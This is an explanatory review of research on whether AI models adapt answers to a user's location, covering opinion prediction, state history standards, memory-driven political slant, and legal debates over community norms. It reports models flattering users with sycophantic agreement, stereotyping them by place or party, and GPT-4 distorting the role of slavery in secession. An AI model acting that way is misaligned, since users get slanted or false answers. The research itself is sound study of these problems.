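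The predicted percentages were closer to the real opinion distribution than the role-played answers were in 77.3% of cases, and their Wasserstein distance from it was smaller by 0.107 on average, on a scale normalized to the range of answers. This is because a model playing a typical member of a group that splits 60 to 40 may give the majority answer all 20 times, which makes the group look unanimous. When asked for percentages, the same model might estimate 55 to 45. Role-playing works better only when the group is almost unanimous.

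Gong and colleagues tested only one small model and found that its predictions were less accurate for conservative groups, especially for their average opinion. If the same is true by place, models would predict opinion less accurately in conservative states, but the study did not compare states.

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that asking models directly for the distribution of answers generally worked better than asking for the same rating 500 times. They tested four models on 144 moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated. The best way to ask depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when it gave a percentage for each answer, but Qwen-3-32B did badly at this, giving usable percentages for only 81 scenarios. It did better when it estimated the mean and standard deviation.

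Individuals' answers were still hard to predict with better questions. Dillion and colleagues also gave Llama 3.3 70B the traits of 16,000 people in 32 countries, including whether they lived in a city or the countryside, and had it predict their views on family life. The correlation between its predictions and their real answers was 0.28. Some of that correlation would come from knowing which statements most people agree with, which requires no knowledge of the individual.

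Accurate percentages can also come from memory. GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023, seven months after the release of the survey that Gong and colleagues used, so the model may have seen summaries of the results. Such accuracy can be misleading, as an early attempt to predict state electorates shows. Just before the 2024 presidential election, Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024), in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, asked a model for each candidate's share of the vote in every state. The model's estimates for 2020, whose results were in its training data, were off by less than half a point on average, but for 2024 it gave Kamala Harris, who lost, a 95% chance of winning.

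### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Changing the question can improve a model's predictions, so poor answers do not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Eriksson and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results whether a model knows little about a society or knows more than the prompt brings out.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang looked for such hidden knowledge inside the models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each producing a new set of numbers, and a final step converts the last set into words. The researchers estimated the opinions of 22 demographic groups from these numbers instead of from the words. The estimates matched the groups' real answers 52 to 66% better than the models' output did. The knowledge appeared in the middle layers, and they traced its loss to the final step.

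If researchers use survey answers to learn how to read the numbers, some of the improvement in these estimates may come from the survey and not from the model. But Jahanparast and colleagues also found features inside the models that respond to particular groups. Changing those features moved the models' answers closer to a group's opinions or further away, so the models use at least some of this information when they answer.

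The groups in that study were demographic, so it remains open whether models also contain more information about regions than their answers show. If a model already has information about how Ohioans differ from Vermonters, developers may only need to improve the prompt or slightly adjust the model's final step. If it doesn't, they will need to supply local surveys or other documents, which may not exist for many small counties.

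## What changes when an assistant learns where its user lives?

When an assistant learns where its user lives, it changes many of its practical answers, for instance by recommending local businesses and citing the state's websites. On political and moral subjects, the changes are smaller and less reliable. In one experiment, models seem to have based their answers about what a state's schools teach on how the state votes, and some of those answers were wrong.

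### How location reaches the model

A location cue is anything that tells a model where a user lives. The user may state it, the assistant may remember it from an earlier conversation, or the app may supply it automatically. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton University study by the Algorithms+Elections Project, reports that models can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory turned off.

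The effect of a user's location depends on how the assistant learns it. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, put 300 questions to small OpenAI and Google models with web search. They either declared a city as the user's location or changed the network location the request came from. OpenAI's model responded only to the declared city. Google's responded only to the network location, and only at the country level, so it treated New York and Los Angeles alike. A tester who changed only the network location within the United States would wrongly conclude that neither model adapts to a region.

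Chen and Koudas measured adaptation by how many cited websites two answers shared, after allowing for the differences that arise when someone asks the same question twice. For OpenAI's model, changing the user's location from one US city to another reduced this overlap by 14 percentage points on questions such as "best plumber near me" and by 17 points on questions whose answer depends on the place, such as the sales tax on a car. It did not reduce the overlap on questions such as which robot vacuum is best. This pattern is sensible, though none of the ten topics was moral or political.

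Without a location, the same model asked for a ZIP code or city in 63% of its answers to "near me" questions. On legal questions, chatbots sometimes assume a location instead of asking. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examined 2,520 answers on subjects such as unemployment insurance and found that the language of the prompt influenced which country's rules the models assumed. It recommends that chatbots ask where the user lives or state which place the answer covers.

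Voters need state-specific information too, because each state runs its own elections. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that the answers directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

### History homework in nine states

US states also set their own curriculum standards, which can treat the same historical event differently. In *Large Language Models in K-12 Education*, Korver, Lazovich and Reda (2026) tested whether models' answers to students fit these standards. Of the three possible targets, standards are closest to the law, since officials adopt them and residents may disagree with them.

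The researchers, who work at Brown University, went through these steps:

1. They chose nine states with detailed standards. California, Maryland and New York usually vote Democratic, Alabama, Tennessee and Texas usually vote Republican, and Florida, Georgia and Michigan are swing states.
2. They had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, describe how each state's standards cover various topics, and used a program to group similar descriptions. They selected five topics on which the states differed: the secession crisis before the Civil War, westward expansion, the Industrial Revolution, the First World War and the Vietnam War.
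3. Llama wrote a question for each topic that sorts texts into three categories, one of them between the other two. For secession, a text can present slavery as the central cause, emphasize states' rights or other causes, or take a mixed position.
4. They asked GPT, Gemini and Grok models for help with history homework on each topic, and Llama sorted the answers into the same categories.

An answer scores 1 for a state whose standards are in the same category, 0.5 if they are one category away, and 0 if they are at the opposite end. If *d* is the number of categories between the answer and the standards on topic *t*, the state's score is

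$$\text{State Alignment}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5}\left(1-\frac{d_t}{2}\right)$$

When the prompt named no state, the models gave similar answers. Their answers were closest to Florida's standards and further from those of Texas, New York and Georgia. The models did not favour liberal or conservative states overall, because states that vote alike often have different standards.

Korver and colleagues then tried three ways of steering the models towards a state:

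- **Naming the state.** The student's question begins "I am a student from" and gives the state.
- **Instructing the model.** A system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the user normally doesn't see, tells the model to follow the standards of the student's state.
- **Supplying the standards.** The model receives a similar instruction together with relevant passages from the standards.

Supplying the standards produced some of the largest improvements, especially for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Georgia, Michigan, Maryland and New York, but it did not always help. Alabama's standards associate the growth of cities with better public health, new opportunities and new kinds of art. Given these passages, Grok 4 mentioned Realism and Impressionism, while Gemini 2.5 Pro focused on crowded, unsanitary housing and moved further from the standards.

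The models wrote shorter and simpler answers for younger students, but naming a state had no significant effect on the answers' length, tone or reading level. A test that measured only style would therefore have missed the changes in how the models explained history.

### GPT-4 on the causes of secession

By default, GPT-4 presented slavery as the central cause of secession. When Korver and colleagues steered it towards Alabama, Tennessee, Texas or Georgia, its account became vaguer about slavery and gave more weight to other political and economic causes. These changes brought the account closer to those states' standards.

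GPT-4 made the same change for Florida, but Llama had classified Florida's standards as presenting slavery as the central cause, so the default answer was right and the change made it worse. If every answer on secession moved from "slavery" to "mixed", Florida's score on that topic would fall from 1 to 0.5, and its overall score would fall by 0.1.

Korver and colleagues infer that models guess a state's curriculum from its politics. A model would not have changed its answer for Florida if it had ignored the state, or if it had known and followed Florida's standards. It would have mistakenly changed its answer if it had assumed that Florida was a typical conservative southern state.

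Grok 4 made a similar mistake in the other direction. Llama classified California's standards as presenting westward expansion mainly from a national point of view, and it classified Grok's default answer the same way. When told to follow California's standards, Grok added that critics saw expansion as an excuse for greed, racism and imperialism. This moved the answer away from the standards, though it may be what people expect a liberal state to teach.

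### How well the study supports this explanation

Two of the system prompts told the model to match the state's "curriculum standards and ideology". This weakens the case, because a model that adjusted its answer to the state's politics was partly following instructions. The California example used one of these prompts. Only the prompts that simply named the state can show whether models take its politics into account without being told to.

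All five states for which GPT-4 became vaguer about slavery had joined the Confederacy, and the other four had not, so GPT-4 may have associated the vaguer account with the South rather than with conservative politics. Adding Virginia and Idaho would help separate the two explanations, since Virginia was in the Confederacy but now votes Democratic for president, while Idaho votes Republican and was never in the Confederacy.

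The Florida result also depends on how Llama classified a few sentences. Florida's standards list sectionalism, slavery, states' rights and the balance of power in the Senate as causes of the war, and separately ask students to analyse the role of slavery. Someone else might reasonably classify the standards as mixed, and GPT-4's vaguer answer would then have matched them better. Llama also classified one Gemini answer as mixed, perhaps because it mentioned other causes first, but this is debatable because the answer said that slavery was "at the heart of all the other disagreements".

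Korver and colleagues inspected the categories themselves and revised the questions until Llama sorted the states the same way each time. That shows the classifier was consistent, but it could still be wrong. They do not report how often human readers agreed with it.

With only five topics, one reclassified answer can noticeably change a state's score. Secession accounts for most of GPT-4's changes. As in Wightman and colleagues' comparison with Europeans, the scoring also favours mixed positions, which never score below 0.5.

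One result does suggest that models were guessing because they lacked information. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the debatable answer above when it was told only to follow Florida's standards. When it was also given passages from the standards, it called slavery "the central and most important cause". The prompt mentioned ideology both times, so the passages probably made the difference.

### Voting advice by place

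An experiment in Japan found that location had little effect on voting advice. Before the 2026 lower house election, *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) asked five models which party each of 36,300 invented voters should support. The voters varied in gender, region, type of area and policy views. A view on a single policy could change how often a model recommended a party by 50 to 98 percentage points. Gender made a difference of at most seven points, and most effects of district and type of area were not statistically significant.

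These results may understate the influence of location. In 24 of the 25 prompt versions, the voter stated a policy view, which left the models little reason to guess from location. Location should matter most in the remaining version, but GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to recommend a party in more than half of those cases. Each model also gave only 216 to 306 answers, too few to detect small regional differences.

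In the United States, the design studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. The models' picks split by party, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

| Model | Party it usually chose | All answers | Districts that heavily favour the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
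| GPT-6.1 Sol | Democratic | 97% | 57 of 67 (85%) |
| Grok 4.7 | Republican | 92% | 47 of 72 (65%) |

Both models mostly chose one party wherever the race was. They chose it somewhat less often in districts that favour the other party, which could be a sign of adaptation or could mean that their usual party had no candidate in some of those races. OpenAI objected that the study used a developer interface and does not show what people see in ChatGPT.

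### ChatGPT's memory before the 2026 midterms

The Princeton researchers avoided that problem by testing people's own ChatGPT accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, they recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The participants installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT about candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. It asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

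Two other models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the political slant of each answer from −3 (most favourable to the Democratic side) to +3 (most favourable to the Republican side). They were not told which answers used memory.

ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so some difference between the settings would arise by chance. The researchers subtracted the usual difference between two answers without memory:

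$$\text{memory effect}=\text{average}\,|\text{on}-\text{off}|-\text{average}\,|\text{off}_1-\text{off}_2|$$

Memory changed the slant of answers by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, counting shifts in either direction. In a separate calculation, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The evidence for the direction is somewhat weaker (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001 for the size of the change).

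A small average change can include a few large ones. One Michigan Democrat asked for voting advice and said that protecting democracy mattered most. The answer without memory scored 0, while the one with memory scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The raters found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The rest of the slant seems to come from what ChatGPT emphasized, since its sources and tone hardly changed.

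The researchers call the analysis preliminary and say the numbers may change. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, which Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy posted on November 18, 2026, gives the same figures with the same warning. People willing to install the extension may also differ from other ChatGPT users.

The audit measures adaptation to a person's party, not their state. Each participant's state was the same in all four answers, and some of the questions named it. If memory had made ChatGPT adapt to Texas, it should have moved answers for Texan Democrats and Texan Republicans in the same direction. Across the five states, memory instead moved Democrats' answers towards the Democratic side and Republicans' answers towards the Republican side. To measure the effect of a state, researchers would have to change only the location in an account.

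### Useful adaptation, stereotyping and flattery

An assistant can respond to a user's location in at least three ways. Suppose a woman in Utah asks about a landlord who refuses to rent to a gay couple.

- **Useful adaptation** takes account of facts or rules that really depend on the place. The assistant explains what Utah law says about housing discrimination.
- **Stereotyping** assumes that a person or place fits the model's picture of a group. The assistant assumes that most people in Utah would side with the landlord, although PRRI found that most of them support laws against such discrimination.
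- **Flattery**, which researchers call sycophancy, tells users what they seem to want to hear. The woman mentions that she sympathizes with the landlord, and the assistant tells her that he is right.

An assistant can't always tell whether a user wants it to consider where they live. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) describes this dilemma for personal identity in general. A model that uses the information may stereotype the user, but one that ignores it serves people worse if they differ from its default assumptions. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall, who helped run the Japanese experiment, suggests that an assistant should take a voter's values "as declared, not inferred". Under this rule, an assistant could apply Utah's law to anyone who says they live there, but it could not assume that they oppose abortion.

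When a prompt gives only a user's state, a model has to infer the user's opinion before it can agree with the user, so its flattery can depend on a stereotype. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested this with political identities. All 13 models changed their positions when the prompt gave a user's identity but no opinion. Most also changed when it gave an opinion but no identity. The model that responded most to identities was not the one that responded most to opinions, so a test of one tendency cannot replace a test of the other.

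Assistants also differ in which users they accommodate. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) randomly varied the user's politics across 7,500 conversations. On abortion, GPT accommodated users of every political identity, Grok accommodated only conservatives, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Gemma is able to adapt to users, since all six systems agreed with them about pineapple on pizza. Grok also adjusted its answers on gun control to users who had discussed only abortion, so it was inferring their views on one issue from their views on the other.

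A model can match a group's opinions more closely and still stereotype its members. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gave seven models demographic profiles of individual people. The profiles raised average accuracy in five, by up to 0.27, but only because the models made people in the same group look more alike. Telling a model that a user lives in Ohio could likewise bring its answers closer to the state's average while making it worse at recognizing Ohioans who disagree with their neighbours.

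Testers can separate the three by changing who lives in the place and what the user believes. The table shows what each would look like if it alone affected the answer.

| Prompt | Useful adaptation | Stereotyping | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user lives in a state whose rules contradict its reputation | Follows the actual rules | Follows the reputation | Follows the opinion the model guesses the user holds |
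| The user lives elsewhere and asks on behalf of a cousin in that state | Follows the actual rules | Follows the reputation | Ignores the cousin's state |
| The user lives in that state but rejects the view it is known for | Follows the actual rules | Follows the reputation | Follows the user's stated opinion |

GPT-4's answer for Florida fits the first row if Llama classified the standards correctly. GPT-4 could be stereotyping, or it may have guessed what a student from Florida would want to hear. Korver and colleagues always told the models that the student was from the state in question, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. It would help to have a user in New York ask the same homework question on behalf of a cousin in Florida.

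## Should an assistant follow local norms?

An assistant should follow local norms closely on matters such as manners, where the right answer depends mostly on what other people expect. It should give local norms almost no weight on questions of fact. Personal decisions that others in the community care about fall in between, and for these the assistant should tell users what people around them expect and let them decide what to do.

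### The case for local norms

Much practical advice depends on local norms. Suppose a newcomer asks whether to bring a gift when invited to dinner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, describe norms as behaviour that a community encourages through conventional patterns of approval and disapproval. Norms are often arbitrary, and some, such as how close to stand to another person, can't be fully written down. But a newcomer who breaks one will meet disapproval whether or not she agrees with it. A national average won't help her, because no single answer works everywhere if half the country's towns expect a gift and the other half find one embarrassing.

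*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of online advice, found that communities gave people in clearly harmful situations permission to act, while language models withheld it. It concludes that a model fitted to the averaged norms of the internet is poorly suited to any particular community.

Communities also have a claim to run their own affairs. Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the most local level that can handle them. A theologian interviewed for *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025) adds that the people most affected by an issue have the greatest stake in it. Subsidiarity also allows for higher authorities where the common good requires them. But *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that communities may legitimately prefer to govern themselves even when a higher authority would get better results, because taking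 part in decisions is valuable in itself. Even if an assistant gave better advice on raising children than a town's grandparents, the town could still object to one company's advice replacing theirs.

There is an argument from numbers too. McConnell (2024), in *Why States Rather Than a Single Consolidated Nation?*, imagines two states of 100 people each. Seventy people in State A and 40 in State B want to ban sports betting. A national majority would ban it everywhere, which pleases 110 people. If each state decides for itself, only State A bans it, and 130 people get the rule they want. In general, if *p* is the national share in favour, *p*ₛ the share in state *s* and *w*ₛ that state's share of the population, state majorities please at least as many people as a national majority does:

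$$\sum_s w_s\max(p_s,\,1-p_s)\;\ge\;\max(p,\,1-p)$$

Deciding a question state by state pleases no more people than deciding it nationally if the majority is on the same side in every state. PRRI found this to be true of laws against anti-LGBTQ discrimination, which have majority support in all 50 states. On legal abortion, deciding by state would please less than an additional 1% of Americans. McConnell also makes exceptions to local control for decisions that affect outsiders, for savings from acting on a larger scale, and for compelling arguments from justice.

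For an assistant, this argument would favour adapting to individuals instead of communities, which its supporters may not want. A state needs one law for everybody, but an assistant could give each of the 200 people the answer they prefer. However, people who want to ban betting usually want their neighbours to stop as well. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* that individual preferences cannot settle what is appropriate in social situations, because that also depends on relationships and shared expectations.

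Finally, any single standard has to be chosen by someone. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome…* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the assumption that reasonable people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They think some disagreements will last, and that societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. In their view, even principles that seem neutral carry the assumptions of whoever wrote them. The default answers of language models are an example, since they tend to be closest to the opinions of liberal and well-educated people.

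Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, want communities to shape the assistants they use. They also want assistants to have much more information about context, including the user's region. They acknowledge that this information can identify people and would need strong privacy protection.

### Community standards in obscenity law

American courts have used local norms as a legal standard for more than 50 years. In the Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), the defendant had advertised sexually explicit books and a film by mass mailing. Five brochures reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager and his mother opened them. The trial judge told the jury to apply the standards of California, and the defendant argued on appeal that the Constitution required national ones. Five of the nine justices disagreed, and set out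 three questions for deciding whether a work is obscene:

1. Would the average person, applying contemporary community standards, find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (shameful or morbid) interest in sex?
2. Does it show sexual conduct, as state law specifically defines it, in a patently offensive way?
3. Does it lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value?

Jurors in U.S. obscenity cases use local standards to judge whether a work is prurient or offensive, but not whether it has value. For value, the Supreme Court later adopted the standard of a reasonable person. The constitutional limits on what a state may ban are also the same everywhere, so local standards cannot reduce protection below a national minimum.

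The majority thought the country was "simply too big and too diverse" for one standard of taste. It saw no reason to make people in Maine or Mississippi accept what Las Vegas or New York tolerates. A national standard could also make material unavailable in places where people accept it. But the "community" in this case was the whole state of California, which, as Justice O'Connor (2002) later observed, includes places as different as Berkeley and Bakersfield.

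The internet made local standards harder to apply, because a website reached every community at once. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 required commercial websites to keep children away from material "harmful to minors", which it defined partly by community standards. An appeals court blocked the law, reasoning that every website would have to satisfy the most puritan community in the country. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002), eight Supreme Court justices held that relying on community standards did not by itself make the law too broad, but they disagreed about whose standards should apply.

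| Justices | View of community standards online |
|---|---|
| Thomas, Rehnquist, Scalia | Publishers must meet the standards of every community they reach, or choose a medium that lets them target particular places |
| O'Connor | The internet needs a national standard |
| Breyer | Congress already meant the standards of the nation's adults |
| Kennedy, Souter, Ginsburg | Local variation may make the law too broad, depending on how much speech it covers |
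| Stevens (dissenting) | The least tolerant communities would decide what everyone else can see |

The law never took effect, and the dispute continues. Mike Lee, a senator from Utah, has proposed a national definition of obscenity, and his office has asked which community's standards should apply online. Critics quoted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) object that a national definition would remove a safeguard for local norms. The technology news site 404 Media describes the bill as stalled.

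### How an assistant differs from a website

An assistant can give different answers in Mississippi and Las Vegas, so neither place has to accept the other's standard. Its user has also asked for the answer, whereas the restaurant manager had not asked for the brochures. A community therefore has less reason to object to a private conversation than to unsolicited mail.

In other ways, an assistant is worse placed than a jury. Jurors live in the community whose standards they apply, while a model has only what it has learned from text. The models that Eriksson and colleagues tested were poor at ranking societies by how acceptable each society found a behaviour. The assistant may also have to guess where the user lives, and even a correct guess is weak evidence of that person's views.

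Kennedy's question in *Ashcroft*, "community standards as to what?", also applies here. States differ widely on abortion, but other subjects may have no regional norm to follow. In 2005 a federal court in New York rejected a photographer's challenge to a related internet law because she had not shown enough variation between communities. Developers who want to vary moral advice by region should likewise have to show that the regions differ.

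### Dissenters and local minorities

An assistant that enforces a local norm sides with the local majority against a minority that can be large. Even in Utah, PRRI found that more than a third of people favoured legal abortion. James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, thought local majorities threatened liberty more than national ones because, as McConnell explains, a faction too small to control the country may still control a state.

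*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how models treat people who would rather not follow a custom. In one situation, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, although the custom is to wait for the host. Mistral's model almost always favored the custom, even when both people preferred to ignore it. Llama and GPT favored personal preferences more often. The models were also more permissive in Western and Latin American settings than in most of Asia and the Middle East. If their permissiveness varied similarly between regions of one country, dissenters would get the least support in the strictest regions, where they may need it most.

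Borah and colleagues also asked people in five countries to judge such situations, and found that agreement was lowest when people judged their own culture. Outsiders may therefore think a norm is firmer than insiders do. Yao and colleagues found a related problem, that leaving subgroups out of a sample changes the estimate of what a community values.

Dissenters have less to fear if the assistant treats norms as information. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which describes a way of generating cultural norms to guide models, recommends presenting them as expectations that apply only in some contexts. Users should be able to contest a norm or decline advice based on it. They can do this only if the assistant tells them when it has taken a local norm into account.

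*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests that dissenters could form a subgroup with its own version of a model. Its example is a group of "bankers for Bitcoin" who disagree with other bankers. Subgroups may suit dissenters who can find each other, but they offer little to someone who can't, such as the only atheist in a village.

### Unjust norms

Some local norms are unjust. Leibo and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that the social pressures that help people cooperate can also stabilize bad behaviour. In their 2025 paper, they say that communities should customize assistants only within "broader societal constraints", and that peaceful coexistence often relies on widely held rules, such as the condemnation of war crimes.

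This answers the objection in extreme cases, but only by giving someone outside the community the final decision. It also doesn't settle where the limits should be. Leibo and colleagues defend the wider rules as practical ways to protect pluralism and prevent conflict, rather than as timeless moral truths. If preventing conflict were the only test, a norm that kept a mistreated minority quiet could pass it.

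One of their examples is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They argue that societies often have to manage such claims instead of simply rejecting them. PRRI found that fewer than half of West Virginians oppose letting small businesses refuse gay customers on religious grounds. An assistant could help a gay couple there find a baker who will welcome them, and tell them that some may not. This uses knowledge of the norm to help the people it disadvantages, which is different from telling the couple that a baker who refuses them is right because many people nearby agree with him.

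Even the helpful answer has a cost. If every couple quietly goes elsewhere, the baker never hears an objection.

### Choosing among overlapping communities

People usually belong to several communities at once. In an example that Kennedy repeats in *Ashcroft*, a parent emails birth control information to a 17-year-old at college. Nobody in the family's home town finds it indecent, but people in the college town might. The rule "follow the local norm" does not by itself specify which town's norm applies.

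An assistant can often tell from the purpose of a question whether to follow local norms. Someone who asks what to wear to a funeral needs to know what the mourners expect, and someone who asks how to address a surgeon needs to know the hospital's customs. If the assistant can't tell from the purpose, it can ask.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that communities write down their norms and have councils adjust how an assistant behaves, much as moderators run an online forum. This is easier for a forum or a congregation than for a town, because people join a forum knowing its rules and can leave if they dislike them. Not all of a town's residents have accepted its customs, and a council elected by the majority might write down only the majority's norms.

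Letting users describe their community's norms has a different weakness, because models often accept false descriptions. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave three models norms that were either true or false for a named country. Qwen adopted 85.3% of the true norms but also 48.9% of the false ones, and Llama and Gemma distinguished true norms from false ones less well. A husband who falsely claimed that wives in his community never handle money might get advice based on that claim.

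### Could assistants make regional differences permanent?

An assistant that tells everyone in a town what the local opinion is may strengthen that opinion. Leibo and colleagues (2024) argue that one person acting alone cannot change what is appropriate among strangers. An assistant that advises thousands of residents has much more influence.

Suppose that 55% of people in one town and 45% in another think it is wrong for women to preach. An assistant that follows the local majority would tell people in the first town that it is wrong and people in the second that it is fine. If one in five of those who disagreed with the advice came to accept it, disapproval would rise to 64% in the first town and fall to 36% in the second. The gap between two rather similar towns would grow from 10 points to 28.

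The assistant could reduce this risk by reporting how opinion divides instead of repeating the majority's view. Residents of the first town would learn that 45% of their neighbours see nothing wrong with women preaching, which might make it easier for those who agree to say so. Accurate information can weaken a norm that survives because people overestimate how many others support it.

Giving the same answer nationwide would also influence people, by pushing both towns in the same direction. It is unclear which policy would change local opinion more.

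### Wedding etiquette

Suppose a man going to a wedding in his partner's home town asks an assistant how much money to give and whether he has to join in the toasts. Local custom should count for more here than in almost any other request, because the right sum is whatever the hosts and guests expect, and a mistake would mainly affect people who share that expectation. The relevant customs are those of the couple getting married and their families, so an assistant that relied on the man's own location could get the answer wrong.

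The couple's wishes can still override the custom. If they have asked for no gifts, he should not bring an envelope, even if the town usually expects one. He may also have a good reason to make an exception for himself. The models that Borah and colleagues tested allowed preferences based on health, diet or identity more readily than those based on convenience or habit. That distinction seems sensible here. A guest who doesn't drink can raise a glass of water, but one who finds toasts boring should probably sit through them.

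### A teenager's doubts about the family religion

A 16-year-old lives in a town where nearly everyone belongs to the same church. She writes to an assistant that she no longer believes, and asks whether to tell her parents. She could lose friends or face serious conflict at home if she does, so an assistant that ignored the local norm could give her reckless advice. But the norm has no authority over what she believes. A common defence of local rule is that people who dislike it can move away, but that doesn't apply to a 16-year-old in her position.

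Her parents and church could appeal to subsidiarity and argue that a distant company should not interfere in how a family passes on its faith. They would have a point if the assistant tried to talk her out of her religion. But if those most affected have the greatest stake, the decision about what to believe is hers. *NORMCRAFT* likewise puts individual agency and protection from harm first when cultural expectations conflict with what a user says they need.

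Dropping the local norm would not make the assistant neutral. Wightman and colleagues found that models' default answers matched people less well the more religious they were, so a default answer might encourage her to leave the church, just as one that follows the local norm might encourage her to stay. The assistant could instead ask what she thinks would happen if she told her parents, whether she would be safe, and whether she trusts any adult, inside the church or outside it. It could also mention that many believers have doubts, and that she does not have to decide everything now.

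### A disputed historical fact

In a hypothetical case, a town holds a festival every summer for its founder, who, according to local tradition, freed all the people he had enslaved. A resident asks whether the story is true. Sale records show that he sold six of them, and historians disagree about what happened to the rest. The assistant should tell the resident what it would tell anyone else, that the tradition is wrong about those six people and the evidence about the others is unclear.

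Leibo and colleagues might object to such a sharp distinction. In their 2025 paper, they largely reject the line between fact and opinion because communities have different norms about what counts as good evidence. But they accept that better information can resolve some disagreements. The townspeople presumably rely on sale records when they buy a house, so they have reason to accept such records as evidence about the founder too.

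Local norms are more relevant to what the resident does with the answer. If she wants to correct the story, the assistant might suggest that she speak to the organizers before the festival. It might also explain why the tradition means so much to families who have told it for generations. GPT-4 went beyond tact when it gave students from several southern states a vaguer account of slavery's role in secession, because it changed the history as well as how it was discussed.

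## How far do the law and developers' own rules settle the question?

The law can settle what an assistant may help someone do in a particular place, if the assistant knows the place and its current rules. It settles much less about what is right, because most moral choices are legal either way and state policy often differs from what most residents want. Developers add their own rules, which mostly tell models to stay neutral on contested questions, but people in one state may be divided over a question that people in another consider settled.

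### The case for following the law

AI agents carry out tasks on a computer for a person or organization. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that these agents should pursue their users' aims but refuse to break the law, especially when they work for a government.

The article argues that two alternatives are inadequate. An agent that does whatever its user intends will help a criminal commit crimes. An agent that also follows its developer's values might refuse, but then a few companies decide what everyone's agents will do. To show how this can go wrong, the article cites Google's image generator in early 2024. Google had tried to make it show a wider range of people. It drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and refused to draw a white couple although it drew couples of other races.

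O'Keefe and colleagues think there is a stronger case for constraining AI agents by law. Elected representatives make the law, and courts can strike it down if it violates people's rights. People largely agree on where to find the law, but they have no comparable list of sources for ethics. When they disagree about what a law means, a court can decide. Developers and users could still give agents many different values if all the agents obeyed the same laws, so a religious school and a secular one could use agents with different outlooks.

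These advantages would help testers too. They can usually find out what a statute requires by reading it, without having to survey thousands of people or allow for sampling error.

The argument about legitimacy is weaker for state law, the kind of law that matters most in a regional test. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a Supreme Court opinion saying that the framers designed Congress so that new laws would need broad agreement. Nearly every state legislature also has two chambers, but one party often controls both of them and the governor's office, so it can pass a law that almost all of the other party's voters oppose.

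The law can also require people to do wrong. An AI agent booking bus seats in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1950 would have had to seat passengers by race, and the federal courts did not end that rule until 1956. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect and that agents may need other constraints as well, but they argue that the law should be the main constraint when following the user's intentions is not enough.

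Existing laws impose duties on people and organizations, so an AI system has no legal duties to obey. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to follow it. O'Keefe and his colleagues want legislatures to impose duties on AI agents directly. Until legislatures do, a developer has to decide which human's duties an agent should take on, for instance those of an employee doing the same job.

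The proposal is also more useful when an assistant acts than when it talks. An agent that orders a restricted drug may help its user commit a crime, but an assistant asked whether abortion is wrong could lawfully give almost any answer in any state.

### Abortion after *Dobbs*

Much of the law in a federation is regional. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the US Constitution does not protect a right to abortion, which allowed states to ban it. Arkansas and Texas banned nearly all abortions. Vermont's voters added a right to reproductive autonomy to the state constitution. An assistant therefore needs a woman's location to tell her whether she can legally have an abortion at ten weeks of pregnancy.

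Knowing where she lives may not be enough. Suppose she lives in a state with a ban and asks about a clinic across the state line. She needs to know the law where the clinic is, and whether any law at home could affect her or a friend who drives her there. An answer that covered only her own state's ban would be accurate but of little use.

### Cannabis under state and federal law

When state and federal law conflict, federal law normally prevails. Cannabis shows why an assistant can't simply apply that rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Status of Marijuana and the Policy Gap with States* (2026) counted 24 states that allowed recreational use and 40 with comprehensive medical programmes as of March 1. At that time, federal law prohibited both recreational and medical use outside approved research.

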